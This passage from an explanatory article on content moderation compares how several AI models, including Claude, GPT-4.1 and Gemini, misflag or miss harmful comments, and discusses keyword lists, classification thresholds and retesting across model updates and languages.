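| Claude 3 Opus | 83 | 373 | 456 | 1,948 | **359** |

GPT-4.1 is the best choice when missing a harmful comment and flagging a harmless one count equally. If a miss counts five times as much, Gemini is slightly better because it misses the least. But if only 1% of comments are harmful, Claude is the best choice even with that weighting, because there are many more harmless comments to flag by mistake.

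The same calculation applies to "liar" in the invented example. The word adds 6 false positives for every 2.2 harmful posts it catches, so it is worth including only if a miss is at least 2.8 times as bad as a false positive. That weighting could be reasonable where a person checks every flag, but less so where the system removes posts automatically.

Even then, lowering the threshold might work as well as adding the list. If the classifier produces probabilities, the team can test this by lowering the threshold for the placebo version until it flags as many harmless texts as the version with the list. If the placebo version then catches as many harmful texts, the listed words provide no benefit beyond that of a lower threshold.

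### When to test again

A result for one model may not hold for its replacement, because models differ in how readily they flag text. With an identical prompt, the three models Muminovic tested wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 9.5% of harmless comments. Any change of model, including an update that a provider makes under the same name, is a reason to rerun the comparison. The team can reuse its labelled texts, so a rerun requires little beyond computing.

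A keyword list needs more testing when it is used in a new language. In Ng and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had an F1 of 89 in Indonesian and 80 in Thai, while DeepSeek ranged from 77 in Vietnamese to 66 in Tagalog. Models had particular trouble with negated hate and with replies that quote hate to condemn it, which are harmless but likely to contain listed words. Test results for the original list don't apply to a translated one, because the translated words have their own harmless meanings and frequencies. For example, the Bengali word for "brother-in-law" is a common insult, but its English translation isn't.

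Usage also changes within a language. A team should regularly add recent posts to its test set and score the words again, starting with slang.
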